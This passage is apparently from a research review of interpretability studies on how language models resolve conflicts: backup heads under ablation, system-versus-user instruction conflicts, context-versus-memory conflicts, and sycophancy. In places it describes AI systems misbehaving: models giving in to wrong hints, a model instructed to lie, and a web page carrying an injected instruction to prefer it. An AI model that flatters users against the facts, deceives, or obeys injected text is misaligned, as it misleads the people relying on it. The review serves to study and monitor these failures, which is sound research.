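When a component is removed, later components often make up for the loss, so the damage can understate the component's effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with the damage from replacing that layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than the direct contribution. If later layers did not compensate, the damage should be at least as large, because the replacement also disrupts later layers that use the output.

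In one example, disrupting attention in layer 18 caused attention in layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer. Some late MLPs that had been suppressing the answer also suppressed it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this work to individual heads and to text from across the training data, and found that this self-repair is imperfect, noisy and different from head to head.

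Self-repair can make a decision look later than it is. When an early head is ablated, many later layers can compensate for its loss, whereas a head near the output has few layers after it. An ablation study may therefore make the early head seem unimportant and the late one essential, even if the early head determined the outcome. McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's direct effect on the output correlated well with the effect of ablating it only in the late layers.

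*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help produce "Mary". Removing all three reduced the model's preference for Mary over John by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

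To find such backups, the researchers measure how much more a component matters once the main heads are gone:

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $S$ is the set of main heads, $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from removing component $u$ in the intact model, $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change from removing $u$ after removing $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change. A component scores zero if removing it has the same effect in both cases, or no effect in either, while a backup scores high. The score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

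The same test could show why Phi-4-mini still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests when Frank disabled its trigger head. If other heads became much more important once the trigger head was disabled, they would be acting as backups, and the trigger head could still normally control refusal. If none did, control of refusal would be spread out even in the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups are dormant at all. They asked four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of this main signal and measured what later components contributed:

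$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

$E_r$ is the support that component $r$ gives to the correct verdict. $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the signal comes from a statement with the opposite answer. Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5. The component then contributes −1 in the intact model and +0.5 once the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases, but a researcher who compared only those two would think it had switched from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it.

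Of the 81 later components that the main signal could reach, 68 reliably responded in this way, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The share that pushed against the signal may be different among other components, because the researchers selected ones linked to words for truth and falsity. On the task with Mary and John, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, so the rule may not explain every backup.

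The two accounts differ over what it means when a late component contributes more after an early one is removed. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, the late component was already responding to the early signal in a fixed way, so its larger contribution is not evidence that the late layers have made the decision again.

### Prompts, scales and averages

The ranking of heads also depends on the prompts. Frank repeatedly resampled the prompt pairs and compared the resulting top-ten lists. Ranking heads by direct attribution gave an overlap of 0.66, about what two lists have when they share eight of their ten heads. Ranking them by the effect of weakening the detection signal in each head gave 0.92, but about half of the heads ranked 7th to 20th still changed with the prompts.

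Sun and colleagues also searched for decision heads on a second task, in which the model chose the best of four web pages, one of which contained an instruction to prefer it. In Llama, L17H24 ranked first on both tasks, but the next two heads were in layers 30 and 31 on factual questions and both in layer 15 on web pages. A study of only the factual questions might therefore place the supporting heads in later layers than a study of only the web pages would. In Gemma, the top head on factual questions, in layer 29, ranked second on web pages, behind a head in layer 28.

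Probabilities can also make an effect look more concentrated than logits do, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn. In Sun and colleagues' results, the decision heads stand out on both scales, but less in logits. Restoring L17H24 raised the correct answer's probability 3.9 times as much as restoring the next best head did, but raised its logit only 2.4 times as much. For Gemma's leading head, the ratios were 5.3 and 2.8.

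An average over questions can rise gradually across layers even when each question switches abruptly, if the switches happen at different layers. Chen and colleagues checked for this with the swapped-label patch by looking at questions one by one. In Llama, no question had recovered even half of the original preference by layer 16, so the change at layer 17 is abrupt. They do not report the same check for the opinion patch, whose effect grows from about layer 12. That growth could be gradual within each question, or it could come from sudden changes at different layers in different questions.

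### The limits of the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the most detailed experiments used models with at most 12 billion. The main exception is the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which does not explain the model's attention.

Most of the experiments on opinions and persuasion also measure a single letter or the first token of a brief reply, so they would miss a change of answer partway through a reply of several paragraphs.

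Researchers also tend to select the clearest cases. Sun and colleagues kept only pairs where the model's chosen option led the next one by at least 10 percentage points, both with and without the persuasive passage. They had found that with smaller leads, tiny numerical differences between computer setups could change the answer. This and their other requirements left 277 of 1,179 candidate pairs for Llama and 142 for Gemma. Chen and colleagues used whichever wrong option shifted the model most. These are sensible ways to get a clear signal, but they exclude near-ties, where late layers would have the best chance of changing the model's choice.

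### An experiment that would separate the views

To tell these views apart, researchers would need to study several conflicts in the same models with the same methods. They could ask each question plainly, with a bare opinion, with a persuasive passage, and with the labels swapped. The opinion should come before the options in some prompts and after them in others, because the order affects which tokens can carry information about it. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests would extend the comparison to refusal. Researchers should keep near ties in the data, measure logit differences, and report results for individual questions.

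They would then patch the vector at every token and layer in both directions, as *How VLMs Plan What's Next* did in one direction, to see where each side's information is held and when it moves. In a second sweep, they would erase the opinion or the harmfulness signal from a given layer onwards, at every token that carried it, to find the commitment point. In a third, they would test each head by replacing its whole output in one run and only its attention in another. Path patching and the test for backups could then show how the important heads depend on one another.

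For a prompt of 100 tokens in a 32-layer model, the first sweep takes 3,200 patches per question in each direction. Testing all 1,024 heads at every token would take 102,400, so it makes sense to start with whole vectors and test heads only where those patches have an effect, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend. The first sweep should be feasible for small models, since Chen and colleagues ran each of their analyses on a single graphics card, with no job longer than four hours.

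The three views predict different commitment points, and the tests on attention heads would add a second check. If attention settles the conflict, the commitment point should come at or just after the layers where replacing a head's attention changes the answer. If resolution is spread out, reversing the outcome should require changing heads in several layers, even after researchers account for backups. The results might also differ between refusal and sycophancy within the same model. In that case, the three views would describe different conflicts, and more than one could be right.

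## Instruction conflicts: does a readable outcome show where the choice is made?

When a developer's system prompt asks for JSON, a data format, and the user asks for plain English, both sides of the conflict are in the prompt, whereas in a dispute over a fact, one side comes from the model's training. Neither instruction is true or false, and a short program can check which one the model followed, so researchers can study thousands of such conflicts. Probes can predict with up to 97% accuracy which instruction the model will follow. However, a probe's success at a layer doesn't show that the model makes its choice there, because the probe can succeed for several other reasons.

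### System prompt against user

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as bulleted versus numbered lists, or starting a reply with "Hello" versus "Greetings". They tested each pair both ways, swapping which constraint came from the system prompt and which from the user. With 50 tasks and several phrasings of each instruction, this made 114,800 prompts for each of eight models.

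Given only one constraint, every model followed it more than 94% of the time. When the system prompt and the user message gave conflicting constraints, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% in Llama-3.1-8B to 96% in the most compliant model. A low share doesn't by itself show that a model ignores the system role, because the model may be following the latest instruction, which is the user's. To control for this, the experiment also put both constraints in a single user message. The table shows how much more often each model followed an instruction in the system prompt than this control would predict.

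| Model | Effect of the system role, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −29 |

Placing an instruction in the system role weakened it in three models. Gemma-3-27B showed no effect, probably because its chat format merges the system prompt into the user's message. Yet 34% of its replies mentioned the contradiction, far more than for any other model, so a model can detect a conflict without using the roles to resolve it.

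### What a 97% accurate probe shows

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then used three methods to train probes on Llama-3.1-8B that predict, from the vector at the last prompt token, which side would win. The simplest subtracts the average vector when the user wins from the average when the system wins. The second is logistic regression, a standard classifier. The third adjusts the difference between the averages for how the vectors vary within each outcome. In the table, 0.5 is chance.

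| Method | Best accuracy | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.81 | 14 | 0.44 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 20 | 0.63 |
| Adjusted mean difference | 0.97 | 26 | 0.81 |

The layer where a probe works best doesn't show where Llama makes the choice, because probes for the same choice work best at three different depths, depending on the direction used. The three directions are also almost unrelated. The cosine similarity between the plain and the adjusted mean difference averaged 0.02 across layers.

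Much of the probe's accuracy doesn't require access to the model's internals. A classifier given only the constraint pair, the phrasings and which constraint came from the system prompt reached 0.80 accuracy. The researchers therefore compare the probe with that baseline rather than with chance, and the probe beats it by 17 points.

Even in this comparison, some of the 17 points could reflect the model's fixed preferences for certain constraints rather than a decision about whom to obey. Suppose a model writes JSON whenever either the system prompt or the user asks for it. It then follows whichever of them asked for JSON. The classifier cannot learn this pattern, because it adds up separate contributions from the constraint pair and the arrangement, and the pattern depends on the two together. A probe can learn it if the activations represent that JSON came from the system prompt.

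Tests on other models also give little sign of a general signal that the model will follow the system instruction. The best probes reached 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b, but they used tokens from the reply (the last one, for Qwen), by which point the model had already started to act on its choice. Probes trained on one category of constraint and tested on another averaged 0.50 accuracy for Qwen and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b.

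*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) found similar limits when the prompt contradicted the model's memory. Probes predicted whether three small Llama models would use the prompt or their memory, and did so more accurately in deeper layers. But the accuracy of probes trained on questions about capitals and Olympic winners mostly fell to about 50% on programming tasks, where the prompt might say that a familiar function no longer exists. The exception was a peak of 81% in layers 18 to 21 of the largest model.

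More fundamentally, the first layer where a probe can predict a choice need not be where the model makes it. With random sampling switched off, the prompt determines the reply, so a powerful enough classifier could in principle predict the outcome from the text alone. A linear probe that succeeds at layer 14 shows that the relevant information is easy to extract there, not that the model was undecided at layer 13.

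### Evidence for an earlier decision

In *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), the choice seems to be made earlier. The study probed the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B using 120,000 prompts with conflicting demands about language, length and keywords. Probe accuracy rose steeply until about layer 10 (relative depth 0.31) and peaked around layer 12 (0.38). Zeng concludes that the model quickly forms a representation of its decision.

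This evidence is weaker than it looks because Zeng does not report how well the prompt's features alone predict the outcome. By layer 10, the model may only have recognised which constraints are present. Zeng cites earlier findings that models often fall back on fixed preferences, such as a preference for longer replies. When they do, the outcome can be predicted from the constraints alone.

Zeng also compared the system role with social cues, such as the claim that over 90% of professionals follow one of the two instructions. Direct logit attribution measured how much the text of each instruction, copied by attention heads, contributed to the first token of the reply. The system instruction's text had the larger share in 6.5% of prompts, compared with 71.0% for the text of the instruction attributed to the majority. Social pressure thus seems to influence the reply more than the system role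 does.

However, the measure can mislead because it divides each instruction's contribution by the sum of the two, which can be negative. If the system's text contributes −3 and the user's +1, their shares are 1.5 and −0.5. The system's text then appears to dominate even though it counted against the token the model chose.

Zeng tried to make the model obey the system prompt by steering it with the difference between the average layer 12 activations for majority cues and for system prompts. The experiment used a single question, the capital of China. In one version, the system prompt asked for fewer than 5 words and the user asked for more than 30. In the other, these demands were swapped. Steering shortened the answer both times. Zeng interprets this to mean that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of role, but it may simply favour short answers. In the first version,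 a random vector also shortened the answer.

Activation patching can suggest an even earlier choice, for reasons unrelated to the conflict. Suppose two prompts differ in one word, the name of the option that the instruction recommends. Replacing that word's vector in the first layer amounts to replacing the word itself, so the model behaves as if it had received the other prompt. A researcher who tries every token and layer and reports the one with the largest effect will often get an answer in the first few layers. Patching that word in the first layer and patching the last token in the final layer both succeed even if the model settles the conflict somewhere in between.

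### Why reading an outcome is not the same as controlling it

If a direction represents the choice, pushing along it should change which constraint the model follows. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with four pairs of constraints: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and the two greetings. They excluded broken replies from the scores. This was necessary because compliance appeared to double at one setting where 98% of the output was repetitive loops.

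Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of intact replies. The researchers trained a logistic regression probe for each pair at layer 12 and averaged the four directions. Adding this average to the activations raised compliance to 53.0%. The adjusted mean difference separated the two outcomes best at that layer, but steering with it raised compliance only to 15.6%.

No single pair's probe worked nearly as well as the average. At a slightly lower strength, the four separate directions gave 11% to 26%, and their average gave 39.5%. A plausible explanation is that each direction combines information about its own constraints with information about whom to obey, and that averaging preserves what the directions share.

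When the system prompt asked for plain text and the user asked for JSON, steering raised compliance to 85%, but when the requests were swapped, compliance stayed near zero. Steering for tense also succeeded in only one arrangement. In these cases, the vector may have pushed towards a format or a tense rather than towards the system prompt. For lists and greetings, compliance exceeded 65% in both arrangements, which a push towards one kind of list or one greeting could not produce. So for two of the four pairs, there is good evidence that steering controls whom the model obeys.

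The best-separating direction fails for a simple mathematical reason. Suppose a vector contains two numbers. The first is on average 1 higher when the system wins, and the second has the same average either way. Both vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, perhaps because both rise with the length of the prompt. If the numbers are normally distributed and each side wins half the time, a probe that uses only the first number is right 69% of the time. Subtracting 0.9 times the second number removes much of the irrelevant variation and raises accuracy to 87%.

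The second number improves the prediction but is unrelated to the choice. If later layers use only the first number to choose, a push of length 1 along the probe's direction raises that number by only 0.74. It also lowers the second number by 0.67, which may disturb something else. With thousands of numbers instead of two, far more of the push can go into numbers that don't affect the choice.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on a whole range of directions:

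$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma_W$ describes how the activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for that variation, as the adjusted mean difference does, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the plain mean difference. The researchers compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, so no direction could do better just by disturbing the model more.

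In three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing were. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

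These concepts are not instruction conflicts, but the result suggests steering with the plain mean difference, which Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not try. They steered with the adjusted mean difference and with logistic regression directions. The plain mean difference was the least accurate of their probes, at 0.81, but it could still be the best direction for steering.

Information can be hard to control even when the model relies on it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors on medical questions that a probe could detect. Steering did not correct them, and the probe's confidence in a given case did not correlate with how much steering changed that case (−0.002). Yet erasing the information lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that the steering direction overlaps heavily with other computation the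 task needs, so steering disturbs that computation too.

### System prompts that are readable at every layer

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model seems to do with it. They gave 17 models 20 system prompts of five kinds, including personas, output formats and safety rules. Probes could identify the kind of prompt at every layer. But compared with having no system prompt, persona prompts substantially changed the overall pattern of activations in an average of 50% of layers, and safety prompts in only 7%.

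Patching suggests that the affected layers matter for behaviour. In 16 of the 17 models, undoing the prompt's effect in the five most affected layers changed replies to coding questions more than undoing it in the five least affected layers. So a probe may be able to identify the system prompt in a layer where the prompt has little effect.

Usama and Chang go further and argue that models register safety prompts but barely act on them, which they see as one reason such prompts are easy to circumvent. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the 100 test questions covered general topics such as facts, reasoning and creative writing, to which safety rules hardly applied. The similarity measure is also insensitive to small changes, and refusal can depend on a single direction in the model's activations. A safety prompt could therefore change the response to a harmful request while changing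 the activations only slightly overall.

### A switch between context and memory

Better causal evidence comes from conflicts between a statement in the prompt and a fact the model has memorized. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a false statement, for example that the capital of France is London, and told them either to rely on the context or to ignore it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for this task and then looked for the layers that determined whether it answered from the context or from memory.

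Replacing the outputs of attention in layers 12 to 16 at the last token switched the answer between London and Paris. When the researchers moved a preference for the context into the other run, the context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to determine which source to use, and later layers seem to retrieve the answer from it. This fits the attention view, and Chen and colleagues found that a user's opinion also takes effect in layers 12 to 16 in Llama. But the role of these layers may not be specific to conflicts, since Llama models also seem to gather information at the last token around this depth in other tasks.

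Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction at layer 16 that controls the choice. They did not train a probe to recognise the instruction. They searched for a direction $u$ of length 1 for which the following replacement would flip the answer:

$$\tilde{h}_t = (I - uu^\top)\,h_t + uu^\top h_s$$

Here $h_t$ is the last token's vector in the run being changed, and $h_s$ is the corresponding vector from a run with the opposite instruction. The intervention replaces $h_t$'s value along $u$ with $h_s$'s and leaves the rest of $h_t$ unchanged.

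The direction also worked without an instruction in the prompt, when its value was set to +6 for context or −6 for memory. The fine-tuned model then gave both answers correctly for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked in the original instruction-tuned model, with 73% correct, and models that were better at the task also separated the two instructions more clearly along it (a correlation of 0.91). These two results make it less likely that the direction exploits a route the model does not normally use, which is a risk with directions found in this way.

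This is strong evidence that the direction can control the choice, but weaker evidence about how a model chooses when nobody tells it which source to trust, because the researchers found the direction by comparing explicit instructions. They also searched for it only at layer 16, the last in the range, so an earlier layer may already have set the value.

### Heads that serve both sides

A simpler account was that some attention heads promote memory and others promote the context. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) located both kinds in later layers, where their conflicting information merges. Removing heads of one kind could increase a model's use of the source promoted by the other.

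Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, showed that a head's role can change with the prompt. Some of their prompts contained a single false sentence, and others contained a coherent paragraph supporting the falsehood. They identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer in the single-sentence prompts. Removing two of those heads reduced that probability when the prompt contained the paragraph. The effect of removing one of them went from +0.13 to −0.17.

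Interventions that work separately can also interfere with each other. When a paragraph supported the false answer, the model gave the true one a probability of 0.03. Removing the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues explain that changing an early head alters what later heads receive, so a later head may no longer do what it did when tested alone.

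Their solution, JuICE, runs the model twice. The first run is normal and records the outputs of only those heads that helped with every type of conflict tested. The second adds scaled copies of those outputs to the same heads, so the correction doesn't depend on activations that the intervention has already altered. Pham and colleagues later compared methods for handling contradictory facts in memory and found JuICE the most robust.

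These results count against the idea that one head always retrieves information from the context and another always retrieves it from memory. They do not rule out a single switch like the one Minder and colleagues found, because the same heads could retrieve different information depending on how an earlier part of the model has set the switch.

### When memory never reaches the last token

The choice between context and memory can also begin before the last token. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) studied models that accept both text and images. Each model first received a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then the subject's name or picture with a question about it. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory in 2% of cases if the prompt named the building and in 83% if it showed a picture.

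To find out why, the researchers prevented the tokens of the name from attending to the false statement in the early layers. The model then shifted strongly towards the answer from memory. Next, they kept the attention blocked but replaced the outputs of the MLPs at those tokens with their outputs from the normal run, and most of the shift disappeared. This suggests that attention to the statement normally stops the MLPs from recalling the stored fact. With pictures, blocking attention changed little. The model takes longer to identify the subject, and Paraselli and colleagues argue that by then it is too late to prevent recall.

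This is some of the best evidence for early resolution, because it traces the effect from attention through the MLPs to the answer. In these cases, the last token receives little of the stored fact, so late layers have much less conflict left to resolve. The researchers examined only a few kinds of question in three models, chosen because the gap between names and pictures was large. The gap was small in the larger Gemma-3-27B.

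Steering results also suggest that it matters which token researchers steer. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) made small models copy from the context by steering at any of several tokens. Making the models answer from memory took steering ten times as strong and worked only at the token in the context that named the false answer. In Gemma2-2B, this raised correct answers from near zero to 66% on one set of questions. Steering at the last token reduced copying but did not bring back the answer from memory, and the researchers conclude that the decision had already been made.

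That conclusion goes too far, because a failed push can mean that the direction was wrong rather than that the layer or token was too late. Minder and colleagues switched larger models, including a Gemma-2 model with 9 billion parameters, to answering from memory by intervening at the last token. They chose their direction for its effect on the answer, whereas Farahani and colleagues used an average difference between prompts. The two studies also used different models and prompts.

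*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) looks more favourable to the late view. In 31 models, the logit lens clearly separated the two answers only in the second half of the network. However, the lens detects only answers that are ready for output, so the model could have selected the source earlier.

Their results on wording are a more serious problem for every attempt to locate the choice. After a false statement about a country's capital, Qwen3-14B never answered from memory when the prompt continued with a plain question, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. A probe trained on one wording could detect a feature of that wording instead of the choice, and the layers that matter may change with the wording.

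### A test of whether the signal is the cause

A readable outcome proves that the activations contain enough information to predict which instruction the model will follow. To show that the signal causes the outcome, researchers have to change only that signal. For system prompts, they could use two runs in which the system and user messages keep the same constraints, but a small change in phrasing makes the model follow the system message in one run and the user message in the other. They would then replace only the value along the proposed direction with its value from the other run. Adding a large vector is a weaker test because it can push the activations outside their normal range.

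The replacement should work both ways and still work when the two sides exchange constraints. Otherwise, it may control a preference for JSON or short answers rather than which side the model follows. It should also work on constraints and wordings that weren't used to find the direction, and work better than random directions that disturb unrelated text equally. Minder and colleagues come closest to this standard, though they studied conflicts between context and memory rather than between system and user instructions.

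A successful replacement at layer 16 would not show that the model chooses there, since an earlier layer, such as layer 12, might have set the value along the direction. Researchers would also need to change the competing instructions' influence at successive layers and see when this stops affecting that value. If it has no effect after layer 12, and replacing the value at layer 16 still reverses the outcome, then the model has chosen by layer 12 and layer 16 only carries the result.

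## When the model gives in, is the correct answer erased or still present?

After a model has answered "hydrogen" to agree with the user, its activations may still contain the correct answer, helium. If they do, a monitor might be able to read it and an intervention might restore it. Three outcomes are easy to confuse. Erasure means the activations no longer contain any information about the correct answer. Re-encoding means the information remains, but in a different form from the one it has when the user states no opinion. Suppression means the usual form remains but is too weak to outweigh the signal for hydrogen.

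### A physician's hint

Joswin and colleagues make the strongest case for erasure. They gave three models questions from US medical licensing exams, each followed by a hint that attributed a wrong answer to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The wrong answer was the same for all four. On questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint cut accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. Hints from people of lower rank had less effect. In Gemma, the resident's hint changed 291 answers, the third-year student's 117 and the first-year student's 68.

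The researchers then trained probes to read the correct letter from the last token's vector in runs without a hint, and applied them unchanged to runs with the physician's hint. When Gemma resisted the hint, the probes remained accurate. When it gave in, their accuracy fell after layer 28 of 42, from above 90% to about 5%, which is below the 25% expected by chance. A linear probe and a small neural network both failed, so Joswin and colleagues conclude that the model erases the correct answer rather than moving it elsewhere.

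That conclusion doesn't follow, because both probes were trained only on runs without a hint. A neural network can learn more complicated patterns than a linear probe, but only patterns that occur in its training data. Suppose that one part of the vector holds the answer the model is about to give, and that under pressure another part, normally empty, holds the answer it would have given otherwise. A probe trained on runs without a hint reads only the first part. Under pressure, it outputs the physician's letter every time, even though the correct letter is still in the vector.

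The order of the prompt also limits what the hint could erase. The hint comes after the question and the options, so it cannot change the model's vectors for them. Anything the model has computed there about the correct answer remains, and the hint could erase the answer only at later positions.

One of the paper's examples also supports this. When asked to reason step by step about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma derived the same correct laboratory values, including low bicarbonate, with and without the hint. With the hint, it then chose the physician's option, which lists high bicarbonate. In another example, however, Qwen changed the medical facts to fit the hint. The paper does not report how often each kind of failure occurs.

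Joswin and colleagues also ran a causal test at the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one. For each question, they subtracted the last token's vector without the hint from its vector with the hint, then added the difference to the run without the hint. This switched 63% to 82% of answers to the hinted option. Adding the full difference reproduces the vector from the hinted run, so the test is an ordinary activation patch. It shows only that the wrong answer had reached the last token by that layer. Adding the average difference across questions switched at most 7% of answers, no more than a random vector did. This would be expected if each difference mostly encodes a particular answer letter, since differences for different letters would largely cancel out in the average.

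### Why rank mattered in one study and not in another

Wang and colleagues found that claims of expertise hardly changed agreement. Joswin and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own result to differences in design. The earlier study described people by skill, for example as able to work independently on common tasks, rather than by a recognised rank such as physician. It also paired expertise with questions at random, so a novice in statistics might give an opinion on quantum computing, and it put the opinion before the question rather than after it.

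Joswin and colleagues also suggest that models discount first-person claims because anyone can claim to be a professor. This cannot be the whole explanation, since expertise made almost no difference in Qwen even in the third-person prompts that Wang and colleagues tested. The remaining possible explanations are the type of description, how well it matches the subject, and the order of the prompt. Neither study varied these one at a time.

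### What an accuracy far below chance means

Suppose that a vector contains no information about which of four letters is correct, and that each letter is correct equally often. Whatever the probe answers, its accuracy is then

$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_{k} P(\text{probe says } k)\, P(k \text{ is correct}) = \tfrac{1}{4} \sum_{k} P(\text{probe says } k) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Even a probe that always outputs "A" scores 25%, so missing information cannot explain a score of 5%. The probe must be using information that systematically points to a wrong letter.

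When there are only two possible answers, such a flip means that the truth is still available, because reversing the probe's output recovers it. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) gave an early example in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, where they told Llama-2-70b-chat to lie about simple true-or-false statements. With the prompts that were best at making it lie, the model answered fewer than 5% correctly. The instruction to lie does not specify an answer, so the model could be wrong this reliably only by using information about the truth.

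Campbell and colleagues trained probes on individual attention heads while the model was answering honestly and tested them while it was lying. In early and middle layers, many probes still worked, some with 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80 (relative depth 0.29), many did very badly, with accuracy as low as 10%, and the probe directions for honest and lying runs were opposite. Reversing a probe with 10% accuracy gives one with 90%. Copying attention outputs from the honest run in layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%, and copying the outputs of only 46 heads raised it to 83%. The researchers suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result. The later probes may instead track the answer the model is about to give.

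This reasoning does not carry over to four options when the prompt names a wrong one. If the vector contains only the physician's letter, a probe that reads it will always be wrong, because the experiment uses only wrong hints. Reversing "B" gives "not B", which still leaves three options. An accuracy of 5% therefore shows that the physician's letter has replaced the correct one in the part of the vector the probe reads. The correct letter may still be present elsewhere in the vector.

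### When other models insist on a wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, found even lower accuracies. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently, then added replies from three other models, all supporting the same wrong option. The replies appeared in the user's message, as the model's own earlier turns, or as the output of a software tool. The table compares some of these conditions with a user who simply insists. "Flipped" means that the vector at layer 25 was closer to the typical vector for the wrong letter than to that for the correct letter. The probe was trained on runs without pressure and was applied to the final layer.

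| Source of the wrong answer | Flipped | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output, weak arguments | 99.75% | 0.5% |
| Model's own earlier turns, strong arguments | 97.75% | 1.5% |
| Three named models in the user's message, strong arguments | 75.75% | 18.75% |
| The user alone | 44.0% | 35.5% |
| Three named models in the user's message, weak arguments | 30.25% | 53.0% |

The 0.5% is thus the extreme case. It is also weak evidence of whether the model still represents the correct answer, because probing the final layer is close to reading the output. The 18.75% doesn't establish that the information is missing either, even though it is near chance. A probe would score about 24% if it read the wrong letter on the 76% of questions that flipped and the correct letter on the rest. Joswin and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the two groups of questions separately.

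Activation patching shows where the pressure takes effect. Replacing the vector from the pressured prompt with the one from the plain prompt had no effect at layers 10 to 12, restored 38% of the correct answer's lost probability at layer 14, and restored 97% by layer 18. Within these layers, patching attention produced nearly all of the effect, and patching MLPs had no measurable effect. This fits the attention view, and the range overlaps with the layers where a user's opinion takes effect in the same model.

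Kumarappan and Mujoo also tried to undo the pressure, and their results are some of the best evidence for erasure at the last token. At layer 19, they reset the 100 features that pressure had changed most to their average values in runs without pressure. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but that of the correct answer rose by only 3.5. At layer 25, they subtracted the average difference between vectors from runs with and without pressure, which lowered the wrong answer's probability by 32.5 points and raised the correct answer's by 10.5.

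If the three other options had shared the freed probability equally, the correct answer would have gained 7.3 points in one test and 10.8 in the other. It gained no more than that in either test, so the model showed no remaining preference for it. But both interventions are crude, because changing so many features or subtracting a large average vector can damage the signals for all four letters and make the options look more alike.

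Replacing one of the three replies with one that supported the correct answer worked much better, cutting the flip rate for named models from 75.75% to 5.25%. But the dissenting reply puts the correct answer back into the prompt, so this result does not show that the model had kept it.

### The case for survival

Pandey argues that models register the user's error and agree anyway. In each of 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the attention heads in two ways. The first ranking was by how much a head's output changed when a user's stated belief was wrong rather than right. The second was by how much it changed when a statement the model had to judge true or false was false rather than true. For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey compared the top $\sqrt{N}$ of each ranking. The two lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

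Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false statements went from 69% to 70%. The heads seem to reduce sycophancy in this model without being necessary for judging statements. They play a different role in Qwen3-8B, where silencing the shared heads reduced sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the statements was at chance level, 50%, both before and after.

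The overlap also depends on the method. Pandey's rankings measure how much a head's output changes, not whether the change affects the answer. Activation patching tests that directly, and Pandey used it to rank the heads again in three models:

| Model | Shared heads among the top 15 in each ranking | Correlation between the two sets of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 0.93 |
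| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.49 |

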